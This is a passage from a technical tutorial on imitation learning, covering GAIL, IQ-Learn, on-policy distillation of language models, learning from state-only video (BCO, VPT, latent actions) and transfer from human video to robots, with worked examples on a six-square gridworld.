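$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a\mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s\mid\pi).$$

On the six squares, the expert's occupancy is 1 for going up from D, 0.9 for going right from A and 0.81 for going right from B. A learner that crosses the puddle has occupancy 1 for going right from D, 0.9 for going up from E and 0.81 for going right from B. The two policies match at B, and practice can reduce the mismatch elsewhere.

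The expected discounted reward of a policy is the sum of ρ(s,a) × r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, where ρ is the policy's occupancy measure and r is the reward function. A learner with the same occupancy measure as the expert therefore earns the same expected reward under every reward function, so it doesn't need to know the true one.

Unlike cloning, this also gives the learner a reason to recover from mistakes, because it matches the expert better when it returns to where the expert would have been. The learner can discover by practice which actions lead there.

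Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, turned this idea into a practical algorithm, known as GAIL. The derivation starts from a form of inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that makes the expert look better than every other policy:

$$\max_r \min_\pi \; \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho_E(s,a)-\rho_\pi(s,a)\big)\,r(s,a) \;-\; H(\pi) \;-\; \psi(r).$$

Here ρ_E is the expert's occupancy measure, H(π) is the policy's entropy, included to reward randomness, and ψ is a penalty on the reward function. Under mild conditions one can swap the maximum and the minimum. The inner problem is then to find the reward that best distinguishes the learner from the expert, and the outer problem is to find a policy that differs little from the expert even under that reward.

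Without a penalty, the reward can grow without limit wherever the two occupancies differ, so only an exact match will do. But demonstrations contain only a small sample of the expert's behaviour. An exact match to that sample would forbid every state-action pair that it happens to lack. Ho and Ermon therefore chose a softer penalty. They wrote the reward as r = −log f, where f(s,a) lies between 0 and 1, and set ψ(r) to the expert's average of r − log(1 − f). The expert's average reward now appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. What remains is

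$$\min_\pi \max_f \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log f(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{E}[\log(1-f(s,a))] - \lambda H(\pi),$$

where λ sets the weight of the entropy. The first two terms are the objective of a classifier that estimates the probability that a pair came from the learner and not from the expert. The best classifier gives f = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E). If one substitutes this back, the result is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, apart from a constant. This divergence is zero only when they are equal.

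The algorithm repeats two steps. First, the classifier trains on fresh pairs from the learner and stored pairs from the expert. Then the learner takes a reinforcement learning step with −log f as its reward. Suppose the learner goes up from D one time in ten and otherwise goes right, across the puddle. Going up from D has an occupancy of 0.1 for the learner and 1 for the expert, so f is about 0.09 and the reward is 2.4. For going right from D, f is 1 and the reward is 0. The learner therefore goes up more often, and its occupancies move closer to the expert's.

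Ho and Ermon compared GAIL with cloning on simulated bodies, using the same network architecture for both. Each demonstration had about 50 state-action pairs, and neither method asked the expert anything during training. Some of the average scores were:

| Task | Demonstrations | Cloning | GAIL | Expert | GAIL's practice steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 | 25 million |
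| HalfCheetah | 25 | 3,719 | 4,840 | 4,463 | 25 million |
| Hopper | 4 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 | 25 million |
| Humanoid | 80 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 | 75 million |
| Humanoid | 240 | 5,661 | 10,362 | 9,575 | 75 million |
| Reacher | 4 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 | 10 million |
| Reacher | 18 | −4.8 | −8.3 | −4.1 | 10 million |

GAIL needed very few demonstrations on the walking tasks, but it needed about as much practice as training from the true reward would have taken. At 20 steps per second, 25 million steps is about two weeks of continuous motion, which is easy to simulate but often impractical on a robot. Cloning did better than GAIL on Reacher, a task in which an arm moves to a target. With four demonstrations, GAIL scored worse there than random actions, which average −43.2.

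### How adversarial training fails

If the classifier separates the learner from the expert perfectly, f is 1 for every pair that the learner produces. The reward is then zero everywhere, so it doesn't indicate which of the learner's actions were closer to the expert's. The learner's objective also shifts during training, because the reward changes whenever the classifier trains. In practice, these problems appear as a classifier with nearly perfect accuracy and a policy that doesn't improve, or as scores that differ widely between training runs.

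The classifier can also tell the expert from the learner by features unrelated to the task. If the expert's recordings are from the morning and the learner practises in the evening, brightness alone separates the two sets of images, and the classifier may not need to learn anything about the task. One test is to show it only the first image of each episode, before anyone has acted. If it can still tell the two apart, it is using an irrelevant feature.

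Restricting the classifier to hand-chosen features is risky because they may leave out what matters. Two older methods in Ho and Ermon's comparison used such features. On the four-legged Ant task with 25 demonstrations, they scored about −5,100 and −3,300, compared with about −70 for random actions and 4,133 for GAIL.

Tasks that end early pose a subtler problem. Since −log f is never negative, each extra step can add to the learner's total reward. A robot may therefore imitate the approach to the dock well but then wander between A and B instead of entering, at least until the classifier learns to recognise the wandering.

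GAIL's objective is still in use. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates it in a study of imitation among several agents. The survey *Learning from Observation* (2025) also covers versions that compare only states, which have their own difficulties.

### Learning one function instead of two

Garg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2021), in *IQ-Learn*, traced much of the instability to training a reward and a policy against each other. Their method learns only a Q-function, which determines both:

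$$\pi_Q(a\mid s)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')}},\qquad V(s)=\log\sum_{a}e^{Q(s,a)},\qquad r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')].$$

If the learned values at D are 7.29 for up and 2.79 for right, the policy goes up about 98.9% of the time, ignoring the other two actions. If the value of A is 8.1, the reward for going up is 7.29 − 0.9 × 8.1 = 0.

IQ-Learn looks for the Q-function that maximises

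$$\mathbb{E}_{E}\big[\phi\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V(s')]\big)\big]-(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_0}[V(s_0)],\qquad \phi(x)=x-\frac{x^2}{4\alpha}.$$

The first term favours high rewards on the expert's pairs, but the square stops them from growing without limit. The second term lowers the value of the starting states s₀, so the Q-function can't assign high values everywhere. The objective has a single maximum when Q is a table. This isn't guaranteed when Q is a neural network, but the network no longer has to be trained against a separate classifier.

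When the learner can interact with the environment, IQ-Learn estimates the second term from a mixture of the learner's and the expert's transitions. It can also run on the expert's transitions alone. With continuous actions, the sum over actions becomes intractable, so a separate policy network has to approximate it.

Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn, given a single demonstration, averaged 5,227 on Humanoid, where the expert scored 5,313 and GAIL 233. On Ant, IQ-Learn scored 4,363, the expert 4,700 and GAIL 2,299. With 20 demonstrations of Atari games, IQ-Learn converged in about 300,000 steps, while GAIL was still near random after a million. These comparisons come from the method's inventors, and GAIL's failure on Humanoid with one demonstration doesn't contradict its success with 80. Still, they show that matching occupancies doesn't require an adversary. The main limitation Garg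 and colleagues give is that the recovered reward depends on the dynamics, so one can't simply reuse it in a different environment.

### Scoring text that the learner wrote

Ross and colleagues also applied DAgger to handwriting recognition. Their program read a word one letter at a time, using its previous guess to help identify the next letter. It recognised 83.6% of characters when they always supplied the correct previous letter in training, and 85.5% when they used DAgger, which trained it on its own guesses.

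A language model also affects the states it reaches, because each token it writes becomes part of the state for the next. Sun and van der Schaar describe the transitions as deterministic and known, since each one only appends a token. The model can therefore practice without a robot or a simulator, although generating text still takes computing time.

On-policy distillation is the closest counterpart of DAgger. The learner, or student, writes a response. The expert is another language model, the teacher, which gives its own probabilities for the next token after every prefix of that response. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the reduction of compounding errors as one of the benefits. The usual objective is

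$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big),$$

where x is the prompt, y is the student's response, and π_θ and π_T are the student and the teacher. The KL divergence is zero when their probabilities agree.

*Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the update as a policy gradient in which each token's reward is log π_T − log π_θ, the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the reward is 0.47. If the teacher gives it 0.05, the reward is −2.30. A response of 1,000 tokens receives 1,000 separate rewards. The paper also describes a version in which a routing function assigns each query to one of several specialised teachers.

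This update scores each token without accounting for its effect on later tokens. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) calls this local supervision. DAgger's supervision is also local, because it fits the expert's action in each state separately.

What the student learns depends on the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. The usual order, reverse KL, lets the student settle on one of the teacher's likely continuations, much as a robot can always pass a pillar on the left. The opposite order, forward KL, penalises the student for giving low probability to any continuation that is likely under the teacher. Forward KL is closer to DAgger with a log loss, because the teacher's choices are the targets.

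Reverse KL has a weakness when the student gives the right token a very low probability. If that probability is 0.0001, the token appears about once in 10,000 samples, so training seldom reinforces it. Calculating the divergence over the whole vocabulary avoids the sampling but takes a lot of computation. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) keeps only the 16 tokens with the highest student probability at each prefix. A good token outside those 16 then gets no direct signal, however high its probability under the teacher.

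The teacher also has to judge text that it would never have written. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* argues that the teacher's supervision becomes less faithful further along the student's response. Suppose the student makes an arithmetic slip in the second line of a solution. The teacher may assign a high probability to a fluent next line that builds on the slip, which rewards the student for continuing the mistake.

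*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) examines what students learn from their own errors. Its main experiments give the teacher only the prompt and the student's text, and a stress test adds the reference solution. A teacher with the solution can notice errors more easily, but it has information that the student lacks, which can cause the problem that Song and colleagues studied. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the teacher's score as a reward whose reliability one has to check on the student's own responses. A falling divergence shows only that the student agrees more with the teacher, so one also needs an independent measure, such as the share of correct answers, to know whether the agreement is useful.

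### Inverse reinforcement learning in place of supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning on text, and IQ-Learn suggests an alternative to it. A language model already computes a score for each possible next token and turns the scores into probabilities by the same formula as π_Q, so one can treat the scores as Q-values. When IQ-Learn runs on expert data alone, its objective becomes

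$$\min_Q\;\mathbb{E}_{E}\left[-\log\pi_Q(a\mid s)+\frac{1}{4\alpha}\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma V(s')\big)^2\right].$$

The first part is the supervised fine-tuning loss. The second penalizes the size of the implied reward and links each token to the text that follows. Suppose two candidate tokens have scores of 5 and 3, the expert chose the one with 5, and the next state has a value of 5. With γ = 1 and α = 1, the supervised loss is 0.13 and the penalty is zero. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the probabilities and the supervised loss unchanged, but raises the penalty to 25. The inverse objective therefore makes the overall level of the scores consistent from one token to the next, which supervised fine-tuning does not. Each token then has an implied reward, which one can inspect or use for further training.

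This version still trains only on the expert's text, so it can't teach a student what to do after its own mistakes. To learn that, the student has to write responses during training, and the objective compares their values with those of the expert's text. No teacher has to score the responses, which helps when the only expert is a collection of human writing. Generating them takes extra computation, and the results on walking tasks and Atari games don't establish that the gain over supervised fine-tuning would justify it. The limitation that Garg and colleagues found in the recovered reward should matter less here, because appending a token works the same way for every prompt.

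## Learning from states or video without recorded actions

Behavioural cloning, DAgger and GAIL all use the expert's actions, but a video of the cleaning robot moving from D to A, B and C doesn't record them. Every term of the cloning loss depends on a recorded action, so the loss can't be computed from the video alone.

Even without recorded actions, a video shows what each action achieved. A learner that knows the effects of its own actions can infer an action from its effect, or practise until it produces the same effects. A learner can also sort the changes in a video into kinds first, and find out later which command produces each kind.

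### Inferring the actions from their effects

An inverse dynamics model gives the probability of each action, given the states before and after it. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, used one to turn state-only demonstrations into ordinary ones. Their method, known as BCO, has four steps:

1. The learner acts at random and records each state, action and next state.
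2. It fits an inverse dynamics model to these records.
3. For each of the expert's state changes, it takes the action with the highest probability under the model.
4. It clones the expert from the states and the inferred actions.

The first two steps don't depend on the task, so the learner can complete them before it has any demonstrations and reuse the model for several tasks. In a task where an arm reaches towards a target, the model's input included the arm's state but not the target's position.

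The learner took 1,000 random steps in a cart-and-pole balancing task, 2,000 in MountainCar (where a weak car has to climb a hill), 5,000 in the arm task and 500,000 in Ant. With ten demonstrations per task, GAIL and an older method needed at least 40 times as much practice to match BCO, although both received the expert's actions. BCO matched the expert at balancing the pole and came close to GAIL on Ant, but did worse than the other methods on MountainCar.

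The MountainCar result may be due to random practice. A car acting at random rarely builds up enough speed to climb, so its records probably contain few state changes like the expert's. Torabi and colleagues also describe a version in which the learner runs its clone, adds the new steps to its records and refits the inverse model and the clone. This improved the results but took more practice. On Ant with five demonstrations, even the smallest setting added about 600,000 steps.

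### When one state change fits two actions

Suppose the robot is at A in two successive frames. Going up and going left both push it into a wall there, so the video can't show which one the expert chose. The learner can pick either, because both keep the robot at A. In general, the ambiguity is harmless if both actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities and have the same reward. But the choice can still matter if the clone is a neural network, because a network that learned "left" at A may also go left at B, which looks similar, and move back to A.

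A more serious case arises if the robot has a fifth action, "dash". Suppose that the wheels slip at D as before, so that going up reaches A only four times in five, while dashing reaches A half the time and otherwise slides into the puddle at E. The video shows a move from D to A. An inverse model that fits the learner's own records perfectly gives

$$P(a\mid s,s')=\frac{b(a\mid s)\,\Pr(s'\mid s,a)}{\sum_{a'}b(a'\mid s)\,\Pr(s'\mid s,a')},$$

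where b(a|s) is how often the learner chose each action while practising. If it went up and dashed equally often, the probability of "up" is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62, and the label is correct. If it dashed three times as often as it went up, the probability of "dash" is 1.5 / (1.5 + 0.8), or about 0.65. The clone then dashes, and its expected reward from D falls from 7.11 to 5.04, although the expert may never have dashed.

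The learner's behavior therefore affects the labels. *Learning from Observation* makes this dependence explicit by defining inverse dynamics relative to a policy. Refitting the inverse dynamics model on the clone's steps can help, because the clone's choices may be closer to the expert's than random ones. But the clone in this example dashes, so refitting on its steps would reinforce the mistake.

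More demonstrations would contain the missing evidence. If the expert had dashed from D ten times, the chance of never sliding into E would be about one in a thousand. BCO can't use this evidence because it labels each state change separately.

When several continuous actions could explain the same change of state, BCO's inverse model averages them. A dial ends at the same angle after half a turn in either direction, so the model averages the two turns and predicts no turn. A frame from the middle of the turn would show its direction, so giving the model more than two frames can help.

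### Labelling 70,000 hours of Minecraft

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022) applied inverse dynamics labelling to online videos of the game Minecraft. To train the inverse model, OpenAI paid people to play normally and recorded their key presses and mouse movements, instead of having the learner practise at random. These players reached most of the situations that appear in the videos, so the researchers could train the model once and leave it fixed.

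Trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings, the inverse model predicted 90.6% of key presses correctly on held-out play and explained 97% of the variance in mouse movements. The researchers then filtered about 270,000 hours of video down to about 70,000, used the model to label the actions, and trained a policy on the labelled video by behavioural cloning.

The inverse model needed about a hundredth as much data as a clone to predict actions equally well. Its task is much easier because it can use frames from after the action. If the inventory screen opens in the next frame, the player has almost certainly just pressed the key that opens it. A clone has only the frames before the screen opens, so it must infer what the player is about to do.

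In a separate test on a smaller set of videos, the clones stopped improving once the inverse model was trained on about 100 hours of labelled play, which Baker and colleagues estimate costs about $2,000. Clones began to make crafting tables, which players need for most tools, only when trained on more than 5,000 hours of video.

Even after training on all 70,000 hours, the clone averaged 0.19 crafting tables per hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the paid players. It made wooden and stone tools only after further cloning on recordings of people building houses.

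VPT's best-known result also required a reward. Baker and colleagues first trained the clone further on videos of the early game, then used reinforcement learning with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After about 1.3 million episodes, the agent obtained the diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute episodes, compared with 12% for people with the same goal. It obtained an earlier item, the iron pickaxe, in over 80% of episodes, while people did so in 57%.

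A randomly initialised network earned almost no reward from the same training. Collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which random play almost never produces. The videos therefore mattered a great deal, mainly as a starting point for reinforcement learning.

This approach works because the people in the videos used the same controls as the agent. The researchers had to filter out recordings from other platforms, and to use videos of a different game, they would have needed recordings of that game labelled with the players' actions.

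### Matching state changes through practice

A learner can also imitate without naming the expert's actions at all. It needs only to practise until each state change occurs as often in its own behaviour as in the expert's. The quantity it matches is the occupancy measure with the actions summed out:

$$\rho_\pi(s,s')=\sum_a \rho_\pi(s,a)\,\Pr(s'\mid s,a).$$

A learner that matches the expert's distribution of state transitions is guaranteed the same expected reward as the expert, as with the full occupancy measure, provided the reward depends only on the state and the next state. If the reward also penalized dashing for draining the battery, a learner could match every state change but earn less than the expert by dashing more often.

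The usual algorithm is a version of GAIL whose classifier receives pairs of successive states. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019), an early survey, cites *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* as one such method. If f is the classifier's probability that a pair came from the learner, a suitable reward is

$$r(s,s')=\log\frac{1-f(s,s')}{f(s,s')},$$

which for the best classifier equals log(ρ_E / ρ_π), where ρ_E is the expert's occupancy.

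This can correct the mistake with the dash. On the first move from D, the expert reaches A with probability 0.8 and stays at D with probability 0.2. A learner that always dashes reaches A or E with probability 0.5 each. The reward for moving to A is therefore log(0.8 / 0.5), or 0.47. The expert never moves from D to E, so a well-trained classifier gives that move a very negative reward. With practice, the learner comes to prefer going up, which never leads to E.

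A learner can match an expert's state changes only if its own dynamics allow them. A slow robot can't reproduce the step-by-step motion of a fast one, even if it can reach all the same places. *Learning from Observation* therefore recommends matching state changes when the expert and the learner share dynamics, and matching only how often they visit each state when their dynamics differ. Matching only visit frequencies ignores the order of the visits. Over many laps, a robot that circles the six squares clockwise visits each one as often as a robot that circles anticlockwise, even though they never make the same move.

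Another approach rewards the learner for being close to the expert's state at the same moment. Torabi and colleagues point out that this assumes both can perform the task at exactly the same pace. A learner that pauses for two seconds can lose reward for the rest of the episode, even if it does everything else correctly.

All these versions require the learner to practise in the environment. Inverse dynamics labelling usually needs less practice when the learner can collect records that resemble the demonstrations. State matching is more attractive when practice is easy to get and many state changes could have come from more than one action.

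### Learning a code for what changed

A latent action is a learned code for what changed between two observations. Two networks produce it together. An inverse model I receives the present frame and a later one and outputs the code z. A forward model F receives the present frame and the code, and has to reconstruct the later frame:

$$z_t=I(o_t,o_{t+k}),\qquad \min_{I,F}\;\big\|F(o_t,z_t)-o_{t+k}\big\|^2.$$

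Here o is a frame and k is the number of time steps between the two frames. No actions appear in the formula, so training can use any video. If the code could store a whole frame, the inverse model could copy the later frame into it. Most methods prevent this by restricting the code, for example to a fixed list of values. The forward model then has to take the scene from the current frame, and the code has room only for the change between the frames.

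On the six squares, five codes would be enough, one for each direction of movement and one for no change. The codes have no names at first, so a policy trained on the video may learn to choose "code 3" at D with nothing to show which action code 3 stands for. One labelled example of the robot going up links code 3 to that action.

Because the codes describe effects, going up and dashing would receive the same code when both lead from D to A. The labelled examples would determine which command the robot issues for that code, so if they include only dashes, the robot will dash.

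The number of values each code symbol can take affects the success rate. Hsu and Stone (2026), in *ELA*, tested several sizes on two simulated tasks from the Libero collection, using 16 symbols for each change. The success rate was 47% with 625 values per symbol, 83% with 6,561 and 57% with 16,807. With few values, the code may merge movements that the robot has to distinguish, while having many leaves more room for irrelevant details.

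There are several ways to tie the codes to commands. Hsu and Stone train a small network, the action decoder, to turn a code into a sequence of robot actions. *CLAW* (Ayalew, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) looks up the most similar code in a small set of videos with recorded actions and uses the action stored there. In 200 runs per task, its policy collected wood in the game Crafter 86% of the time, compared with 25% for random actions. It opened a drawer with a simulated robot arm in only 13.5% of runs, though that was still the best of the methods compared. These results suggest that looking up similar codes is much less reliable for controlling an arm than for choosing among a game's few commands.

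*Videos are Sample-Efficient Supervisions* (Liu, Li and Zhao, 2025) shows that the learner can also create the labels by practising. It first learns codes from the expert's videos, then clones them into a policy and tries this policy out. Each step gives it a real action and the frames before and after, which it uses to learn how to translate codes into actions. A better translation improves the policy, which then produces more useful practice. This is close to the repeated version of BCO, except that the learner has already learned from the videos which kinds of change to distinguish.

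With 100,000 practice steps and no rewards or expert actions, the method reached expert level on the video game Bossfight and on a simulated reaching task. On 24 of 28 tasks, it used practice more efficiently than the compared methods, including reinforcement learning methods that received the true reward. The expert videos came from the same environments the learner practised in, so these results don't show that the method would work equally well with videos of a different body.

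### When the expert has a human body

Video of people handling objects is far more plentiful than robot demonstrations, but it doesn't include robot actions. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews methods that use video from cameras worn by people. A hand and a gripper differ in shape and in how they can move, and cameras on a person and a robot have different views. The video also doesn't show how hard the hand is pressing.

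The correspondence problem is to find what one body must do to achieve the same result as a different body. A person may lift a mug with two fingers through the handle, while a robot with two flat jaws may have to lift it by the rim, so the jaws will follow a different path from the fingers.

The earlier methods have trouble when the demonstrator is a human and the learner is a robot. An inverse model trained only on frames of a robot gives unreliable labels for video of a human hand. A classifier that compares raw video can separate the expert from the learner just by detecting skin. The human and robot data must first be put into a common form, and researchers have tried several.

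Retargeting recovers the hand's motion and converts it into robot motion. Software first estimates the hand's joint positions in each frame. If the camera moves, it must also separate the hand's motion from the camera's. An optimiser then looks for robot positions that follow the hand as closely as possible within the robot's joint limits. Some methods also remove the human arm from the video and draw a robot in its place, so the policy trains on images like those it will receive when controlling the robot. Wang and colleagues report that two such systems, Phantom and EgoEngine, worked in their tests without robot demonstrations.

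Shared latent actions remove the need to estimate the hand's pose. If the same code describes a hand moving a cup to the left and a gripper doing so, the policy can use both human and robot demonstrations to learn which code to choose. The action decoder needs labelled data only from the robot. However, the reconstruction objective does not guarantee that the hand and the gripper will receive the same code.

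Joint training converts human and robot data to one action format and trains a single policy on both. EgoMimic, for example, describes the paths of the human hand and the robot's gripper in camera coordinates. The robot recordings also teach the policy which joint commands to issue. The timing and coordinates of the two kinds of data have to match. Wang and colleagues point out that even when they do, the same action in this format may have different physical effects for a hand and a gripper.

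| Approach | What it uses from human video | What it needs from the robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retargeting | Hand motion, sometimes contact with objects | A model of its body; sometimes no demonstrations | Tracking errors and unknown forces |
| Shared latent actions | A code for each visual change | A small set of labelled demonstrations | Codes can describe the camera or background |
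| Joint training | Hand motion in a format shared with the robot | Labelled demonstrations | The same motion can have different effects |

Retargeting is the natural choice when the hands are clearly visible and there are few or no robot demonstrations. Latent actions suit large video collections where hand tracking is unreliable. But in *From Human Videos to Robot Manipulation*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) consider it an open question whether these compressed codes can represent the complex movements of a robot hand with many joints. Most results so far are for simple grippers. Many systems also combine these approaches, so it is hard to tell how much each one contributes.

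### What human video has added in experiments

Hsu and Stone tested latent actions on five real tasks, including stacking bowls and opening an oven. For each task they used 10 robot demonstrations with recorded actions and 40 videos of human demonstrations. Their method succeeded in 70% of trials. A diffusion policy that used only the robot demonstrations succeeded in 48%, and earlier latent-action methods succeeded in 8% to 33%.

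Three of those earlier methods learned their codes from over a million human and robot recordings, so a lack of video doesn't explain their poor results. In these methods, the codes stay fixed while the policy trains. Hsu and Stone instead alternate between adjusting the codes and adjusting the policy, so that the policy can predict the codes and the decoder can turn them into actions. To keep this training stable, they align both with features from an existing image model. Without this alignment, the success rate on some of the tasks fell from 83% to 45%.

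Access to human video wasn't enough to improve results. Another method used both the human and the robot videos to learn image features, then trained a diffusion policy on those features. It succeeded in 38% of trials, a lower rate than when the human video was ignored.

The human video didn't help on every task. The new method opened the oven in 6 of 20 trials, and the plain diffusion policy did so in 7 of 20. A one-trial difference is too small to show which method is better, but the new method showed no large advantage on this task.

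Feng and colleagues list earlier latent-action methods that used between 90 and 13,000 hours of human video. *GeoLAM* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) used 19,860 hours, and its latent-action codes came from this video alone. The researchers then trained a policy on 100 robot demonstrations of placing a bowl on a plate, and compared it with Fast-WAM, a policy of similar design without latent actions.

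| Experiment | Video without actions | Labelled robot demonstrations | Success with latent actions | Success of comparison policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and Stone, five real tasks | 40 human demonstrations per task | 10 per task | 70% | 48% |
| Hsu and Stone, simulated Libero-10 tasks | 45 robot demonstrations per task | 5 per task | 54% | 31% |
| Xie and colleagues, familiar scenes | 19,860 hours of human video | 100 | 95% | 95% |
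| Xie and colleagues, changed scenes | 19,860 hours of human video | 100 | 90% | 65% |

The changed scenes contained either a new bowl or a different tablecloth and additional objects. Xie and colleagues ran 20 trials for each result, so the last row compares 18 successes with 13. Two equally good policies would differ by at least that much in about one in eight such comparisons. On two simulated benchmarks, their policy beat Fast-WAM by less than one percentage point. The human video may have made the policy more robust to changes in appearance, but the evidence for a large benefit is weak.

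The case for unlabelled video is stronger when labelled demonstrations are scarce. All the videos in the Libero-10 experiment show the same simulated robot, which isolates the effect of the missing actions. With five labelled demonstrations per task, latent actions raised the diffusion policy's success rate from 31% to 54% and did better than two methods that track the motion of points in the video. However, the policy without latent actions trained on each task separately, while the latent-action policy first trained on videos of all ten tasks, so some of the gain may come from videos of the other tasks.

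### Codes that describe the camera or the background

The reconstruction objective favours any code that helps predict the later frame, whether or not it relates to the action. If a person wearing a head-mounted camera turns their head while picking up a cup, the head movement changes nearly every pixel. The most useful code for reconstruction then describes the head movement, which is of no use to a robot with a fixed camera, and may omit the small motion of the fingers.

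One can detect this by freezing the codes, training a very simple model to predict recorded robot actions from them, and measuring its error on held-out demonstrations. A high error means the codes contain little usable information about the action. On LARYBench, a benchmark of this kind, Xie and colleagues measured an average squared error of 0.97 for LAPA, an earlier method, and 0.29 for their own.

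Their method separates the hand's motion from the camera's using another model that tracks points through the video during training. For each pair of frames, the method subtracts the median shift of all points in the image. If most of the background moves 12 pixels left and the hand moves 4 pixels right, the remaining motion is zero for the background and 16 pixels right for the hand. The codes must predict this remaining motion as well as the later frame. Without this extra training signal, the error was 0.46. Subtracting one shift can't remove every effect of a moving camera, since near objects move further across the image than distant ones when the camera moves sideways. Xie and colleagues say that complex camera motion and severe occlusion still need work.

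A code can also contain too much of the later frame. Ayalew and colleagues test for this during training by having a model predict the later frame from the code alone. A code for "the hand moves left" shouldn't include what the kitchen looks like, so an accurate prediction means the code contains part of the picture. They adjust the inverse model to make this prediction worse, while still rewarding accurate predictions from the code and the present frame together.

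The opposite failure is a code that contains almost no information. This can happen when the codes and the policy train together without precautions, because a constant code is easy for a policy to predict. One can detect it by swapping codes between clips. If the forward model still predicts the later frames just as well, it isn't using the codes.

A good code must also be predictable before the action happens. To check this, Hsu and Stone measure the error in the recovered robot actions twice, first using codes taken from the real pairs of frames, then using codes predicted by a policy that receives only the present frame. If the first error is already high, the codes lack information about the action. If only the second is high, the codes contain that information but the policy can't predict them, perhaps because they also describe random camera shake.

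These tests are useful for rejecting bad codes but don't replace running the robot. In Hsu and Stone's experiments, a simple model recovered actions more accurately from Villa-X's codes than from LAPA-DINO's, yet Villa-X succeeded in 27% of real trials and LAPA-DINO in 33%.

### Motions that the robot can't reproduce

A retargeted motion may require a robot to reach too far or bend a joint beyond its limit. Software can detect this before the robot moves by checking each position against a model of the robot's body. Speed needs a separate check, because a robot may be able to reach two positions but not move between them as quickly as a hand can.

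A motion can pass all of these checks and still fail. Suppose a robot lifts a glass by perfectly following the hand motion estimated from a video. The glass slips if the grip is too weak and may break if it is too strong, and the video doesn't determine the right force. Errors of a few millimetres in the estimated hand position can also make the gripper miss the glass.

Playing the motion back in a physics simulator exposes some of these failures. The comparison should use the object's path, because the gripper may follow its planned path exactly while the glass stays on the table. Some retargeting methods include such a simulation and adjust the motion until the contact holds. The simulation uses assumed values for friction and weight, so a motion that works there still needs a test on the real robot.

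Wang and colleagues recommend reporting what fraction of the human demonstrations remains usable after conversion. A low fraction wastes data and can bias what remains. If a robot can't reach the top shelf, filtering removes every demonstration that uses it, leaving no examples of what to do with objects there. Discarding a whole demonstration because of one impossible movement also discards the useful steps around it. A learner that tests which steps it can perform may be able to keep those and find a short detour around the one it can't.

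## Learning from an expert whose abilities differ

In Price and Boutilier's implicit imitation, the learner treats the expert's state changes as evidence and decides how to use it according to its own reward. The learner doesn't need to copy the expert or even see the expert's actions.

The expert doesn't have to cooperate with the learner. Price and Boutilier's *Imitation and Reinforcement Learning in Agents with Heterogeneous Actions* gives the example of a newly upgraded group of lifts in a large building. The old controller has already adapted to the building, so the new one could learn by observing it, even if the two have different commands. Their method assumes that someone has matched the expert's states to the learner's, so it doesn't solve the correspondence problem that makes it difficult to learn from human video.

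### Turning the expert's moves into values

Suppose for now that the learner can do everything the expert does. The learner watches the expert and counts how often the expert moves from each state to each other state. These counts give an estimate of the expert's transition probabilities, Pr_E(s'|s), which are not conditioned on actions. Price and Boutilier call this step model extraction in *Implicit Imitation in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*.

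The learner also practises, and so builds a model of its own actions, Pr_L(s'|s,a). It combines the two models in the augmented Bellman equation:

$$V(s) = R_L(s) + \gamma \max\Big\{ \max_a \sum_{s'} \Pr\nolimits_L(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),\;\; \sum_{s'} \Pr\nolimits_E(s'\mid s)\,V(s') \Big\}.$$

The last sum is the expected value of doing whatever the expert does in that state. The rest is the ordinary Bellman equation. Since we assume the learner can also take the expert's action, this sum would change nothing if both models were perfect. It matters early in learning, when the learner knows little about its own actions.

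Suppose a robot on the six squares knows where the dock and the puddle are but not what its four commands do. It watches the expert go once from D to A, B and C. If it treats the observed frequencies as probabilities, the equation gives B a value of 9, A 8.1 and D 7.29. These values are correct, and the robot has them before it moves. It still has to find out which command leads from D to A, but it knows to aim for A. A robot moving at random from D would need about 17 moves on average to reach the dock.

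The expert's record is usually more reliable than the learner's own in the states that matter, because the learner spreads its practice over many states and all the actions in each, while the expert takes the same action every time it visits a state.

The equation uses the learner's own reward, R_L, so an expert with a different goal can still be useful where its route overlaps with a good route for the learner. Elsewhere, the expert's sum is not the largest, so it does not affect the maximum. With several experts, the learner includes a sum for each in the maximum, so it may follow different experts in different states.

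Price and Boutilier added this equation to prioritized sweeping, a reinforcement learning algorithm that first recalculates the states whose values are likely to change most. Whenever the expert leaves a state, the learner updates its estimate of the expert's transitions from that state and applies the augmented equation to it, a step called an augmented backup. This directs the learner's computation towards the states the expert visits.

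### Deciding whether to trust the expert's record

The expert may rarely or never visit some states, and the learner can't send it there. The learner's estimate of the expert's transitions in such a state is little more than its prior. If the value computed from this estimate is too low, it doesn't affect the maximum, but if it is too high, the learner may keep believing it for a long time.

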